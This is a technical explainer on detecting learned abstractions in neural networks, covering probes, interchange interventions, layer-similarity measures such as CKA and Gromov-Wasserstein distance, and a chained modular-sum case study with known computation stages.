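# Detecting learned abstractions in neural networks with controlled synthetic tasks

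## What a learned abstraction is, and how a synthetic task makes it checkable

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Its builders choose the architecture and training data, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights, which may number in the billions, until the outputs are right. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network carries out. Researchers have built many tools for recovering those steps, but when a tool indicates that a network computes some intermediate quantity, there is usually no independent record to check the result against.

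A synthetic task supplies at least part of such a record. It is an artificial problem, often a small one in arithmetic or logic, whose designer has specified every intermediate result between question and answer. The *ground truth* is what the designer knows, independently of the method under test, about which variables a network computes and where. How much the designer knows, and how certainly, depends on how they produced the network.

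### Layers and representations

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new one. An input's *representation* at a given point in the network is the list produced there, and the individual numbers are activations.

Many of the networks in this field are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, word fragments or, in arithmetic tasks, single numbers) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*. *Attention heads* carry information from one token's position to another. *Feedforward layers*, also known as MLPs, rework the numbers at each position separately. Both kinds of component read from the residual stream and add their results back into it, and a set of attention heads followed by a feedforward layer makes one block. Leaving aside some rescaling,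 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after block ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the encoded input and every other term is what one set of components added. Adding does not erase. Unless some component happens to cancel it, information from the input stays in the stream long after anything has a use for it.

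Researchers can choose what counts as "a given point". In *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) recorded 93 representations in a transformer with only three blocks, because they also counted the quantities that attention heads compute internally.

### One intermediate variable

Take two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to 4, and define

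c1 = (a + b) mod 5
c = (c1 + b) mod 3

where "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5. For a = 4 and b = 3, the first sum is 7, so c1 = 2. The second sum is 2 + 3 = 5, so c = 2. A network trained on this task sees a and b and has to output c. The quantity c1 is an *intermediate variable*, something the designer computes on the way from input to answer. (The example is a shrunken version of the chained sums that Gao and colleagues used.)

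A *learned abstraction* is a representation that encodes an intermediate variable, drops the input details irrelevant to it, and is used by later layers. Each criterion needs its own test, because a representation can meet any one of them and fail another. An *abstraction stage* is a run of consecutive layers that together compute one intermediate variable. A network that followed the designer's steps would have one stage for c1 and another for c.

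The clause about dropping details only makes sense for the part of the representation that carries c1. Five inputs give c1 = 2, namely (2,0), (1,1), (0,2), (4,3) and (3,4), and a representation of c1 should treat all five alike. But the network needs b again for the second sum, so it has to keep b somewhere alongside c1. Together, c1 and b preserve all the information in the input, because a = (c1 − b) mod 5. A whole layer can therefore remain as informative as the raw input even when the network has done exactly what the designer intended.

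### Reading a variable out

The obvious way to look for c1 is to train a *probe*, a small separate model that predicts a variable from a representation. A linear probe can use only weighted sums of the activations. If the probe predicts c1 correctly, c1 is decodable from that representation.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the probe may be computing c1 itself. Suppose the network receives a and b as two plain numbers, and a probe reads them before the first layer. A linear probe can form a + b but fails on the wrap-around, because sums of 2 and 7 both give c1 = 2 while the sums between them give other values. A probe with a hidden layer can learn the wrap-around or memorise all 25 cases, so it can find c1 with perfect accuracy before the network has computed anything.

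Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information about the input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They propose a control task in which each word gets a random label that stays fixed for that word, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words.

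Results like these are a good reason to prefer linear probes, but a linear probe can fail even when the variable is present, because the variable may be encoded in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore treats a negative probe result as weak evidence that the variable is absent.

### Changing a variable and watching the answer

Even a sound probe result does not show that any later layer depends on the variable. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that a probe can detect a property that the network's own task does not require. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a tiny network that adds three digits i, j and k. Its hidden layer holds three numbers, i + j, i + j + k, and k, with output weights of 0, 1 and 0. The first number is exactly i + j, so it passes the tests of decoding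 and of dropped detail, but it has no effect on the output, which comes entirely from the second number.

Testing whether a network uses the information it encodes requires changing its activations. In an *interchange intervention*, researchers run the network on one input (the base), replace some of its activations with those from another input (the source), and let the remaining layers compute the output. They compare this output with the prediction of a *causal model*, a small diagram of variables and rules that represents a hypothesis about how the network solves the task. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with sums of three digits. The base (1,2,3) sums to 6 and the source (4,5,6) sums to 15. If some location in the network holds the sum of the first two digits, replacing its contents with those from the source should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, rather than 6 or 15.

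In the modular example, let the base be a = 4, b = 3, with answer 2. The source a = 1, b = 3 has c1 = 4. If we insert that value into the base run, the later layers should combine c1 = 4 with the base's own b = 3, changing the answer to (4 + 3) mod 3 = 1. But the source's own answer is also 1, so swapping a location that held the entire input, or only a, would produce the same change. Other sources with c1 = 4 distinguish these cases better. The table gives the network's answer for the same base under different assumptions about what the swapped location holds.

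| Contents of the swapped location | Source a=1, b=3 | Source a=0, b=4 | Source a=2, b=2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, for both sums | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b, for the second sum only | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| the whole input | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| nothing that later layers use | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The three columns together identify c1, but no single column does, because accidental matches are common with three possible answers. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network answers as the causal model predicts.

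IIA can show that a hypothesis about a network is wrong even when the network answers every input correctly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small logic network that gets all four possible inputs right but has an IIA of 81.25%. Of the 32 possible swaps (two variables, with 16 ordered pairs of inputs each), six give an answer the causal model does not predict.

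The figure should also be compared with a baseline, which is above zero. In the modular example, a location the network doesn't use would score 36%. Swaps there never change the output, and the causal model also predicts no change when the two values of c1 leave the same remainder on division by 3, as they do in 9 of the 25 combinations. Geiger and colleagues dealt with this by concentrating on swaps that should change the answer.

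They also ran probes and interventions on the same language model, BERT, which they had fine-tuned to judge the logical relation between two sentences. A program generated the sentences from templates, so the researchers knew details such as the logical relation between the sentences' object nouns, including any adjectives (as in "odd idea" and "idea"). Probes found that relation at nearly every location tested, even after correcting for selectivity. Interventions on it had the predicted effect on the answer at only a few locations, so the model did not use most of what the probes found to produce its answer.

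### When the ingredients pass for the result

The interchange test also cannot distinguish a location that holds c1 from one that holds a and the b used in the first sum, before they are added. Swapping both values also swaps their sum, so the second location would reproduce the top row of the table exactly, even though it does not yet contain c1.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a BERT model that compared sentences differing in one word. The causal model had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". At the ninth layer, that variable reached an IIA of 100%. The researchers then split the same representation into one part for each word's identity, and the split version still scored up to 98%. At that layer, the network was storing the two words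 and had not yet reduced them to a relation.

A second network in the same paper gave the opposite result. It had to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The variable "the first pair matches" reached an IIA of 99% in the first layer, while the attempt to find the first object's identity inside that representation scored 51%, where guessing gives 50%. This is a very clean example of a learned abstraction, because the network represents the relation and uses it to answer, and the researchers could not recover the object's identity from that representation.

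In both experiments the "location" was a set of directions in the space of activations, which the researchers found by searching for the rotation that gave the highest IIA. This search raises the same worry as a strong probe. Even when the search was limited to rotations, IIA on an untrained random network rose above chance once its hidden layer was vastly larger than its input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the search may use any invertible non-linear map, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. It also reports 100% IIA on language models with random weights. A high IIA is therefore evidence only if the map is restricted, and the usual restriction, linearity, is itself an assumption about how networks store information.

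### How much the designer knows

With the weakest kind of ground truth, the designer knows the steps that define the task but nothing about the steps the network uses. For instance, a network could solve the modular example without forming c1 by computing c = (a + 2b + w) mod 3, where w is 1 if a + b is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. This formula gives the right answer for all 25 inputs. If a method finds no c1 in a network that has learned this task, the method may have missed it, or the network may not compute it.

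In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it summed three numbers perfectly. They then measured IIA at each layer for each way of grouping the sum. Up to layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the network had added them all. In between, the hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers first fitted better than the other two pairings, but no partial sum fitted fully at any layer. The change from one stage of abstraction to the next can therefore be gradual, and a method that draws a sharp boundary through such a network may be adding a boundary that isn't there.

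Training can also force the steps into chosen layers. Gao and colleagues trained the first block of one network, through a temporary linear layer, to output c1 together with b, which the next sum would need. They then froze that block and trained the second on the next intermediate sum, and so on. They trained another network on the same task from end to end. In the network trained block by block, the designer knows that c1 is available by the end of block one, but not how later layers use it, because the second block could still use leftover traces of a in the residual stream.

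The most reliable ground truth comes from controlling the computation itself. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program directly into transformer weights. Interchange intervention training instead constrains the weights during training, by penalising the network whenever swapping activations between inputs gives a different output from the same swap in the causal model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found in *INTERPBENCH* that parts of the network with no counterpart in the causal model can still influence the output, even when the other parts behave perfectly. Their stricter version also swaps the parts with no counterpart and penalises any effect on the output.

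For an ordinary trained model, nobody has specified the intermediate steps for continuing an arbitrary piece of text, so there is no agreed list of variables to look for. Training scores only the output, so it doesn't assign steps to particular layers, and gradient descent sets the weights without producing a program. Gupta and colleagues describe this difficulty in terms of *circuits*, the subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out a given computation. Showing that a procedure for checking circuits works requires some known true circuits, and nobody has these for the models people most want to understand. Researchers have sometimes used circuits that human experts worked out by hand instead, but those also come from interpretability research and may be wrong in the same ways.

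## How the distance between two layers is measured

Probes and interchange interventions both require a named variable, so they are little help when nobody knows which variables to try, whereas comparing layers with one another does not require one. If a network's representation barely changes over several layers, then changes sharply and settles again, the sharp change may mark the boundary between two abstraction stages. The main difficulty with this method is deciding what counts as a change.

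### Why subtraction fails

Suppose researchers run n inputs through a network and record the activations at two points. This gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. One table can be subtracted from the other only if they have the same number of columns, and layers often differ in width. In the transformer that Gao and colleagues trained on chained sums, each token is represented by 128 numbers in the residual stream, 32 in each attention head and 512 inside a feedforward layer.

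Even when the two layers have the same width, the columns of X and Y need not correspond, because the role each neuron learns depends partly on the random starting weights. More generally, rotating a layer's activations leaves the network's output unchanged if the opposite rotation is built into the next layer's weights. X and Y can therefore differ in every entry even when the two layers arrange the inputs identically.

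The residual stream is a partial exception, because successive points along it have the same width and largely share their coordinates. *Tracing Representation Progression* reports that within a single transformer, the cosine similarity between an input's vectors at two hidden layers agrees with the more elaborate measures described below. However, this simpler measure doesn't work for comparing the stream with an attention head.

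Any usable measure has to ignore some differences. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, say a measure should be invariant to exactly those transformations under which the user regards two representations as equivalent. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue for ignoring only rotations (including reflections) and uniform rescaling, not every invertible linear map, even though the next layer's weights could undo any such map. They prove that a measure that ignores all these maps cannot distinguish between any two representations whose n rows, one per input, are linearly independent. A researcher who ran 100 inputs through layers of 128 neurons could therefore easily find all the layers equally similar. Such a measure would also discard the directions in which activations vary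 most, on which networks trained from different random starts tend to agree.

### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, gets around both problems by comparing inputs with each other inside each layer before it compares the layers. Write x_i for the representation of input i in the first layer and y_i for its representation in the second. The distances within the layers are

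D_ii' = ‖x_i − x_i'‖ and E_ii' = ‖y_i − y_i'‖

Both tables have n rows and n columns, whatever the widths of the layers. RSA is the correlation between their entries:

RSA(X, Y) = corr(D_ii', E_ii') over all pairs i < i'

Rotating or shifting a layer's activations does not change the distances between them, and multiplying all the distances by the same factor does not change the correlation. However, RSA is a family of measures, and these properties depend on which version is used. The original version, as Klabunde and colleagues describe it, fills the tables with correlations between activation vectors instead of distances, and a rotation can change those correlations.

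Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead of distances. In its linear form, after subtracting each column's mean from X and Y,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ around a matrix means the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The numerator looks as if it compares neurons, but Kornblith and colleagues show that it equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of (x_i · x_i')(y_i · y_i'). It is large when pairs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a geometric reading, in which CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred similarity tables. The result lies between 0 and 1. Rotation and uniform rescaling do not affect it, but stretching one direction more than another does.

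One can also just subtract the distance tables:

F(X, Y) = (1/n²) Σ_ii' (D_ii' − E_ii')²

This distance belongs to a family that Klabunde and colleagues list as norms of the difference between similarity matrices. Rotating or shifting a layer's representations does not change the distance, but rescaling them does.

All of these measures compare each input's representation in one layer with the same input's representation in the other. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025), which compares image models with human judgements, identifies this fixed mapping as an assumption of RSA. Optimal transport does not require this assumption.

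### From Wasserstein to Gromov-Wasserstein

Give each input an equal mass of 1/n. A *coupling* is a table Π in which Π_ij is the amount of mass that goes from input i in the first layer to input j in the second. Its rows and columns must each sum to 1/n, so that all the mass leaves and every place receives its share. The Wasserstein distance uses the cheapest such table:

W²(X, Y) = min over Π of Σ_ij Π_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖²

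The term ‖x_i − y_j‖ is the distance from a point in one layer to a point in another, so the Wasserstein distance can be used directly only when the two layers share a space. *LaCoOT* (2025) trains networks to minimise a variant of this distance between their intermediate features, so that whole layers can be removed afterwards. In general, though, two layers may not share a space, which is also the problem with subtraction.

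The Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance compares distances within one layer to distances within the other. With the squared loss, its objective is

GW²(X, Y) = min over Π of Σ_ii'jj' (D_ii' − E_jj')² Π_ij Π_i'j'

Suppose the coupling sends two inputs i and i' from the first layer to j and j' in the second. The bracket is the difference between the distance from i to i' and the distance from j to j'. Squaring makes any mismatch positive and gives large mismatches disproportionate weight. The product Π_ij Π_i'j' weights the squared difference by how much mass moves from i to j and from i' to j'. The sum runs over all pairs and all their possible destinations, and the minimum picks the coupling that best preserves distances overall. The formula uses only distances within each layer, so the layers can have different widths and even different numbers of inputs. The distance between the layers is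 the square root of this minimum, but the figures below are for the minimum itself.

If a coupling sends every input to itself, the GW sum equals F. The GW minimum is taken over all allowed couplings, including this one, so it is at most F.

### Four inputs and three layers

A small example with four inputs, each with mass 1/4, shows how much this freedom can matter. Layer A puts inputs 1 and 2 at one point and inputs 3 and 4 at another, a distance of 1 away. Layer B also has two points a distance of 1 apart, but groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Layer C puts all four inputs at distance 1 from each other, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

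For A and B, let the coupling send 1 to 1, 2 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 4. Inputs 1 and 2, which share a point in A, go to 1 and 3, which share a point in B. Likewise, inputs 3 and 4 share a point in A and go to 2 and 4, which share a point in B. Inputs from different points stay at distance 1. Every term in the GW sum is therefore zero, so the objective is 0.

For A and C, it helps to expand the square. As Liang and Yang (2026), in *A Provably Convergent and Practical Algorithm for Gromov–Wasserstein Optimal Transport*, write it, the objective is two constants minus a cross term:

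Σ D²_ii' / n² + Σ E²_jj' / n² − 2 Σ D_ii' E_jj' Π_ij Π_i'j'

There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. Eight are at distance 1 in A and twelve in C, so the constants are 0.5 and 0.75. No distance in C exceeds 1, so the sum in the cross term is at most 0.5. The objective is therefore at least 0.5 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.25, and matching every input to itself reaches this value.

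If each input stays matched to itself, the distance differs between A and B for four of the six pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, 1 with 3, and 2 with 4). These account for eight of the 16 ordered pairs, so F = 0.5. The centred coordinates are (−½, −½, ½, ½) in A and (−½, ½, −½, ½) in B. Their inner product is 0, so the CKA is also 0.

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| GW objective (0 = same) | 0 | 0.25 |
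| F, inputs matched to themselves (0 = same) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Linear CKA (1 = same) | 0 | 0.58 |
| RSA on distances (1 = same) | −0.5 | undefined |

(RSA has no value for A and C because all the distances in C are equal, and a constant has no correlation with anything.)

By GW, A and B are the same and C is different, but by the fixed-matching measures, F and CKA, B is further from A than C is. The Wasserstein distance depends on where the layers lie. If A and B use the same two points on a line, it is 0, and moving B 10 units along the line raises it to 10. Layer C needs three dimensions, so its Wasserstein distance from a one-dimensional layer is undefined until someone chooses how to place the line in the larger space.

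### What re-matching can hide

GW distance can therefore miss a boundary between abstraction stages. In the small modular task, where c1 = (a + b) mod 5, one layer could store b by sending the 25 inputs to five equally spaced points, with five inputs at each, and the next layer could store c1 in the same way. Researchers are looking for this kind of change, but the GW distance between the two layers would be 0. Linear CKA measures similarity, and between the same layers it would be 0, its lowest value, because each value of b occurs exactly once with each value of c1.

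GW does respond when the number or sizes of the groups change. For example, the final answer c takes only three values, and a layer that stored them as three points at distance 1 from each other would have a GW objective of at least 0.13 from the layer storing c1. So the changes GW can't detect are those from one variable to another with the same geometry. Real layers usually hold several things at once, so a GW objective of exactly 0 is unlikely.

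Re-matching happens in trained networks. Gao and colleagues plotted the couplings for a batch of 16 Yelp reviews and five randomly chosen pairs of BERT layers. Each coupling paired the reviews one to one but did not match every review to itself. They argue that this favours GW because Wasserstein and Euclidean distances would struggle with such a case. But the researchers know which review is which in both layers, so re-matching discards information they already have.

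Two similarity tables can be correlated even when GW matches few of their items correctly. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) compared colour similarities judged by people with typical colour vision against distances in two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB. The human similarities had a correlation of 0.60 with RGB and 0.71 with LAB, but GW, which isn't told which colours correspond, paired only 5.38% and 4.30% of them correctly, close to chance. The paper takes this as evidence of structural differences that a correlation misses, which is reasonable for that question. For layers, the result suggests reporting the share of inputs matched to themselves alongside the distance. When that share is low, the GW distance compares the overall shapes of the two layers and gives little information about what happened to individual inputs.

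GW still has advantages that can justify re-matching. It needs neither shared coordinates nor equal widths, so the same measure can be used for the residual stream, the attention heads and the feedforward layers. It also works when there is no correspondence between inputs, as when comparing two datasets. A true GW minimum well above zero is strong evidence of a change, since no relabelling of the inputs can explain it. In Gao and colleagues' network with known stages, GW placed c1 closest to the output of the block trained to compute it.

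RSA, CKA and F also work without shared coordinates or equal widths. GW adds the freedom to re-match points, which is hard to justify inside a single network because the correct matching is known. Computing F as well adds almost no computation. When a pair of layers has a small GW distance but a large F, two variables might share a geometry.

### Matching neurons instead of inputs

Optimal transport can also keep the inputs fixed and match the neurons. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, describe each neuron by its column of activations, one number per input. Since both layers received the same inputs, a column from X and a column from Y have the same length, and subtracting them makes sense. For layers of p and q neurons, the distance is

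d(X, Y) = √( min over P of Σ_ij P_ij ‖X_(·i) − Y_(·j)‖² )

where X_(·i) is column i of X, and P is a coupling whose rows sum to 1/p and columns to 1/q. With equal widths, the best coupling is a one-to-one matching of neurons. With unequal widths, a neuron can split its mass between several partners. This is an ordinary Wasserstein distance, but between neurons.

In the four-input example, layers A and B need only one neuron each. After centring, their columns are the two vectors given above for CKA, which are √2 apart, so soft matching detects the regrouping and GW does not.

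Unlike the other measures that handle unequal widths, soft matching changes under rotation. Khosla and Williams intend this, and they found that individual neurons' responses recur across networks more often than chance would predict, even in deep layers, so the axes of a representation are not completely arbitrary. The drawback is that soft matching can give a large distance between two layers with identical geometry.

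*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) computes the soft-matching cost for every pair of layers across two networks, then solves a second transport problem that matches whole layers. A layer in a shallow network can then spread its mass over several layers of a deeper one. Between two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, activations reconstructed from this matching correlated at 0.558 with the real ones on held-out text, compared with 0.505 when each layer was matched only to its single best partner.

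| Measure | Allows unequal widths | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by uniform rescaling | Keeps inputs matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA on distances | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Wasserstein | no | no | no | no |
| GW | yes | yes | no | no |
| Soft matching | yes | no | yes, after normalising | yes |

### Finding the best coupling

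Computing the Wasserstein distance is a linear problem because each term of its objective contains only one entry of the coupling. The GW objective is generally nonconvex because each of its terms contains a product of two entries. An algorithm that decreases the objective at every step can therefore stop without reaching the global minimum.

Gao and colleagues used a conditional-gradient algorithm from *Optimal Transport for structured data with application on graphs* (Vayer, Chapel and colleagues, 2018). For GW, it works as follows.

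1. Start with a coupling that spreads each input's mass evenly over all the inputs in the other layer.
2. For each i and j, calculate how quickly the objective would rise if more mass went from i to j. This is G_ij = 2 Σ_i'j' (D_ii' − E_jj')² Π_i'j'.
3. Treat G as a table of ordinary transport costs and find the cheapest coupling for it.
4. Move from the current coupling towards the new one, by whatever fraction of the way lowers the GW objective most. The objective is quadratic in that fraction, so a formula gives the answer.
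5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the objective stops falling.

Calculating G directly would take about n⁴ operations. With the squared loss, the expansion used for A and C reduces this to about n³, mostly as matrix multiplication. For 1,000 inputs, each step then takes a few billion operations instead of a trillion, plus the ordinary transport problem in step 3. Gao and colleagues still used only a random 1,000 of their roughly 3,500 inputs, which cut the time per distance from two minutes to five seconds. Their network with 93 representations has 4,278 pairs to compare, so at those speeds a full set of distances takes about six hours instead of six days.

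Vayer and colleagues note that the algorithm converges to a local stationary point, which need not be the global minimum. For layers A and B, spreading the mass evenly makes every entry of G the same, so all couplings tie in step 3. If step 3 happens to return the coupling that matches each input to itself, step 4 finds no improvement, and the algorithm stops at 0.5 although the true minimum is 0. Such exact symmetry is rare in real activations, but a computed GW distance is always only an upper bound on the true one. It is sensible to run the solver from several starting points and keep the lowest result, as *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) did when comparing people's emotional responses with those of language models.

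Newer solvers mostly improve speed and reliability. Entropic methods make each step easier by adding a term that favours spread-out couplings. However, *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025) notes that running time that grows with the cube of the number of points remains a bottleneck. Low-rank approximations can run in nearly linear time in favourable cases. Liang and Yang prove that their method converges even if it solves each step only approximately, but again to a stationary point. According to their review, semidefinite relaxations can sometimes certify that a solution is the global minimum.

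### Scale

Because GW compares raw distances, it depends on the size of the activations as well as their arrangement. Doubling every distance in layer A leaves the grouping of the inputs unchanged, but the GW objective between A and its enlarged copy is 0.5, twice the value between A and C.

Layers in a network often differ in scale. If the neurons in two layers vary by similar amounts, distances in a layer of 512 neurons will be about twice those in a layer of 128, only because the distance formula has four times as many terms under the square root. Representations in the residual stream can also grow as blocks add their outputs to it. A researcher could easily mistake either effect for a new stage of computation.

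The simplest remedy is to divide each distance table by its own mean before comparing them. The enlarged copy of A then matches A, while A and C still differ (the objective becomes 0.67). Other measures use similar corrections. Kornblith and colleagues set the width of a non-linear version of CKA from the median distance, and Klabunde and colleagues describe a topological measure that divides distances by their 90th percentile. The median and the 90th percentile are less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme values. The study of emotional responses equalised the whole distribution of similarities before running GW. That would be risky when comparing layers, because A and C differ partly in their proportion of short distances.

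Dividing by the mean also has a drawback, because it removes changes in size that the network may use. Results with and without the division measure different things, so GW distances from two papers are comparable only if both treated scale the same way.

### From distances to proposed stages

To look for stages, researchers compute the chosen distance for every pair of layers and arrange the results in a square table, with the layers in order along both sides. In a heatmap of this table, a run of similar layers appears as a square of low values on the diagonal. The edges of these squares are the proposed boundaries between stages.

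In a network whose four layers have the arrangements A, A, B and C, a GW heatmap shows the first three layers as one square of zeros, with the only boundary before the last layer. A heatmap of F also shows a boundary between the second and third layers, where the grouping of the inputs changes. Both heatmaps are correct, but a researcher relying on the GW heatmap would propose two stages where there are three.

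Spectral clustering groups layers automatically. It converts distances into similarities, which are higher for closer layers, and treats the layers as nodes in a graph whose edges are weighted by similarity. If S is the matrix of similarities and T is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the method finds the eigenvectors of T − S with the smallest eigenvalues. Strongly linked layers get similar entries in these eigenvectors, and a standard clustering algorithm uses the entries to sort the layers into k groups. Gao and colleagues applied this method to GW distances between the blocks of a fine-tuned BERT.

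The user normally chooses k, and the method returns k groups whether or not the network has k stages. It also ignores the order of the layers, so a group can contain layers 3 and 9 but none in between, which would not be an abstraction stage as defined here.

Other clustering methods rely on the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two layers is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), similarity measures that break this rule complicate clustering. The squared GW objective breaks it. For copies of layer A at one, two and three times the original size, the objective is 0.5 between each copy and the next size up, for a total of 1, but 2 between the smallest and the largest. Taking the square root of the objective restores the triangle inequality.

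A few extreme inputs, or the residual stream itself, can also produce blocks in a heatmap without any change in what the network computes. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, analyse an idealised stream in which every layer adds something unrelated to all earlier additions, with the same pattern of variation each time. The linear CKA between an earlier layer ℓ and a later layer m is then ℓ/m, which gives 0.67 for layers 2 and 3 and 0.95 for layers 20 and 21. The later layers therefore look like one large block, although each adds as much new material as an early layer does.

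Gahtan and colleagues condense the CKA table into a single number, the effective depth, which equals the number of layers if they are all unrelated and 1 if they are all identical. The idealised stream scores below 2 however many layers it has. They also measured sixteen language models on 10,000 passages of web text. Those with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30, despite having 32 to 64 layers. They caution against concluding that the models waste their depth, since accumulation alone gives a low score and CKA cannot detect a layer that only rotates the representation.

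GW would give a different result for the same idealised stream. If the additions follow a normal distribution, the cloud of inputs grows from layer to layer but keeps its shape. If the distances between inputs in each layer are then divided by their mean, the GW distance between any two layers would approach 0 as the number of inputs increased, because GW can match each input to whichever one occupies a similar place in the other layer's cloud. Without the division, the GW distance would reflect how much the stream had grown between the two layers.

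## Chained modular sums: recovering three known stages with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance

Gao and colleagues, who work at IBM Research, tested the GW distance on a network whose stages they had fixed in advance. Their task chains three modular sums. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 58, and the designer's steps are

c1 = (a + b) mod 59
c2 = (c1 + b) mod 31
c = (c2 + b) mod 17

For a = 40 and b = 30, the first sum is 70, so c1 = 11. Then 11 + 30 = 41 gives c2 = 10, and 10 + 30 = 40 gives c = 6. The network receives only a and b as input and must output c.

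The change of modulus at each step matters. If all three moduli were 59, the chain would collapse into c = (a + 3b) mod 59, and a network would have no reason to form c1 or c2. Different moduli rule out that shortcut, but a network could still count wrap-arounds, as in the smaller modular task, and never store c1 or c2. The answer also equals

c = (a + 3b + 9w1 + 3w2) mod 17

where w1 is 1 if a + b is at least 59 and 0 otherwise, and w2 is the number of whole times 31 goes into a + 2b − 59w1. In the example both are 1, and 130 + 9 + 3 = 142 leaves a remainder of 6.

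There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 input pairs, so researchers can run all of them through the network. Gao and colleagues trained on a random 80% of the pairs and validated on the other 20%. They took the architecture and training procedure from earlier work on modular addition. The procedure uses the whole training set as one batch, makes 26,000 passes over it and strongly penalizes large weights.

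### Three networks

The main test case is Model L (L for layer-wise), which Gao and colleagues trained block by block, freezing each block before training the next. They used temporary linear layers to train block 1 to output c1 and b, and block 2 to output c2 and b. They then trained block 3 to output c.

Model E has the same task but was trained end to end, with only the final answer scored. Model 0 is a single block that computes one sum, (a + b) mod 59. All three networks reached 100% accuracy.

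The designer of Model L therefore knows that a linear layer can read c1 and b from the output of block 1, and c2 and b from the output of block 2, but does not know where inside each block c1 and c2 first appear. For Model E, the designer knows only where c is, at the end, because a network that counted wrap-arounds would be just as accurate. Model 0 is a useful control because it has no intermediate variable, so any boundary that a method draws inside it cannot be a boundary between two of the designer's sums.

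### The 93 representations

Each block supplies 31 representations, most of them from its four attention heads. A head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get keys, queries and values. The products of queries and keys are the attention scores. The softmax function turns the scores into an attention pattern, a set of shares that add up to 1, and the head's output is the average of the values weighted by those shares. That makes six per head and 24 per block. The other seven are the block's input and output, the combined output of the heads, the stream after attention, the feedforward layer's hidden neurons before and after their non-linearity, and the feedforward layer's output.

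The table numbers them from 0 in order of computation, which fits the positions that Gao and colleagues give for the attention scores.

| Representation | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block input | 0 | 31 | 62 |
| Keys, queries and values | 1–12 | 32–43 | 63–74 |
| Attention scores | 13–16 | 44–47 | 75–78 |
| Attention patterns | 17–20 | 48–51 | 79–82 |
| Head outputs | 21–24 | 52–55 | 83–86 |
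| Combined attention output | 25 | 56 | 87 |
| Stream after attention | 26 | 57 | 88 |
| Feedforward hidden layer, before and after the non-linearity | 27–28 | 58–59 | 89–90 |
| Feedforward output | 29 | 60 | 91 |
| Block output | 30 | 61 | 92 |

Each block's output is the next block's input, so positions 30 and 31 hold the same numbers, as do positions 61 and 62.

### Distances to the known variables

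Gao and colleagues first treated the known values of c1 as if they were a layer and computed the GW distance from them to each of Model L's 93 representations. They did the same for c2 and c.

| Variable | Nearest representation in Model L | GW distance |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | output of block 1 | 0.02 |
| c2 | output of block 2 | 0.03 |
| c | nine tied, including the outputs of blocks 2 and 3 | 0.04 |

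For c1 and c2, the nearest representation is the one where training had put the variable. For c, nine representations are tied, including the output of block 2, which comes before the network has done the last sum. Someone who did not already know where c is computed could not tell from these distances.

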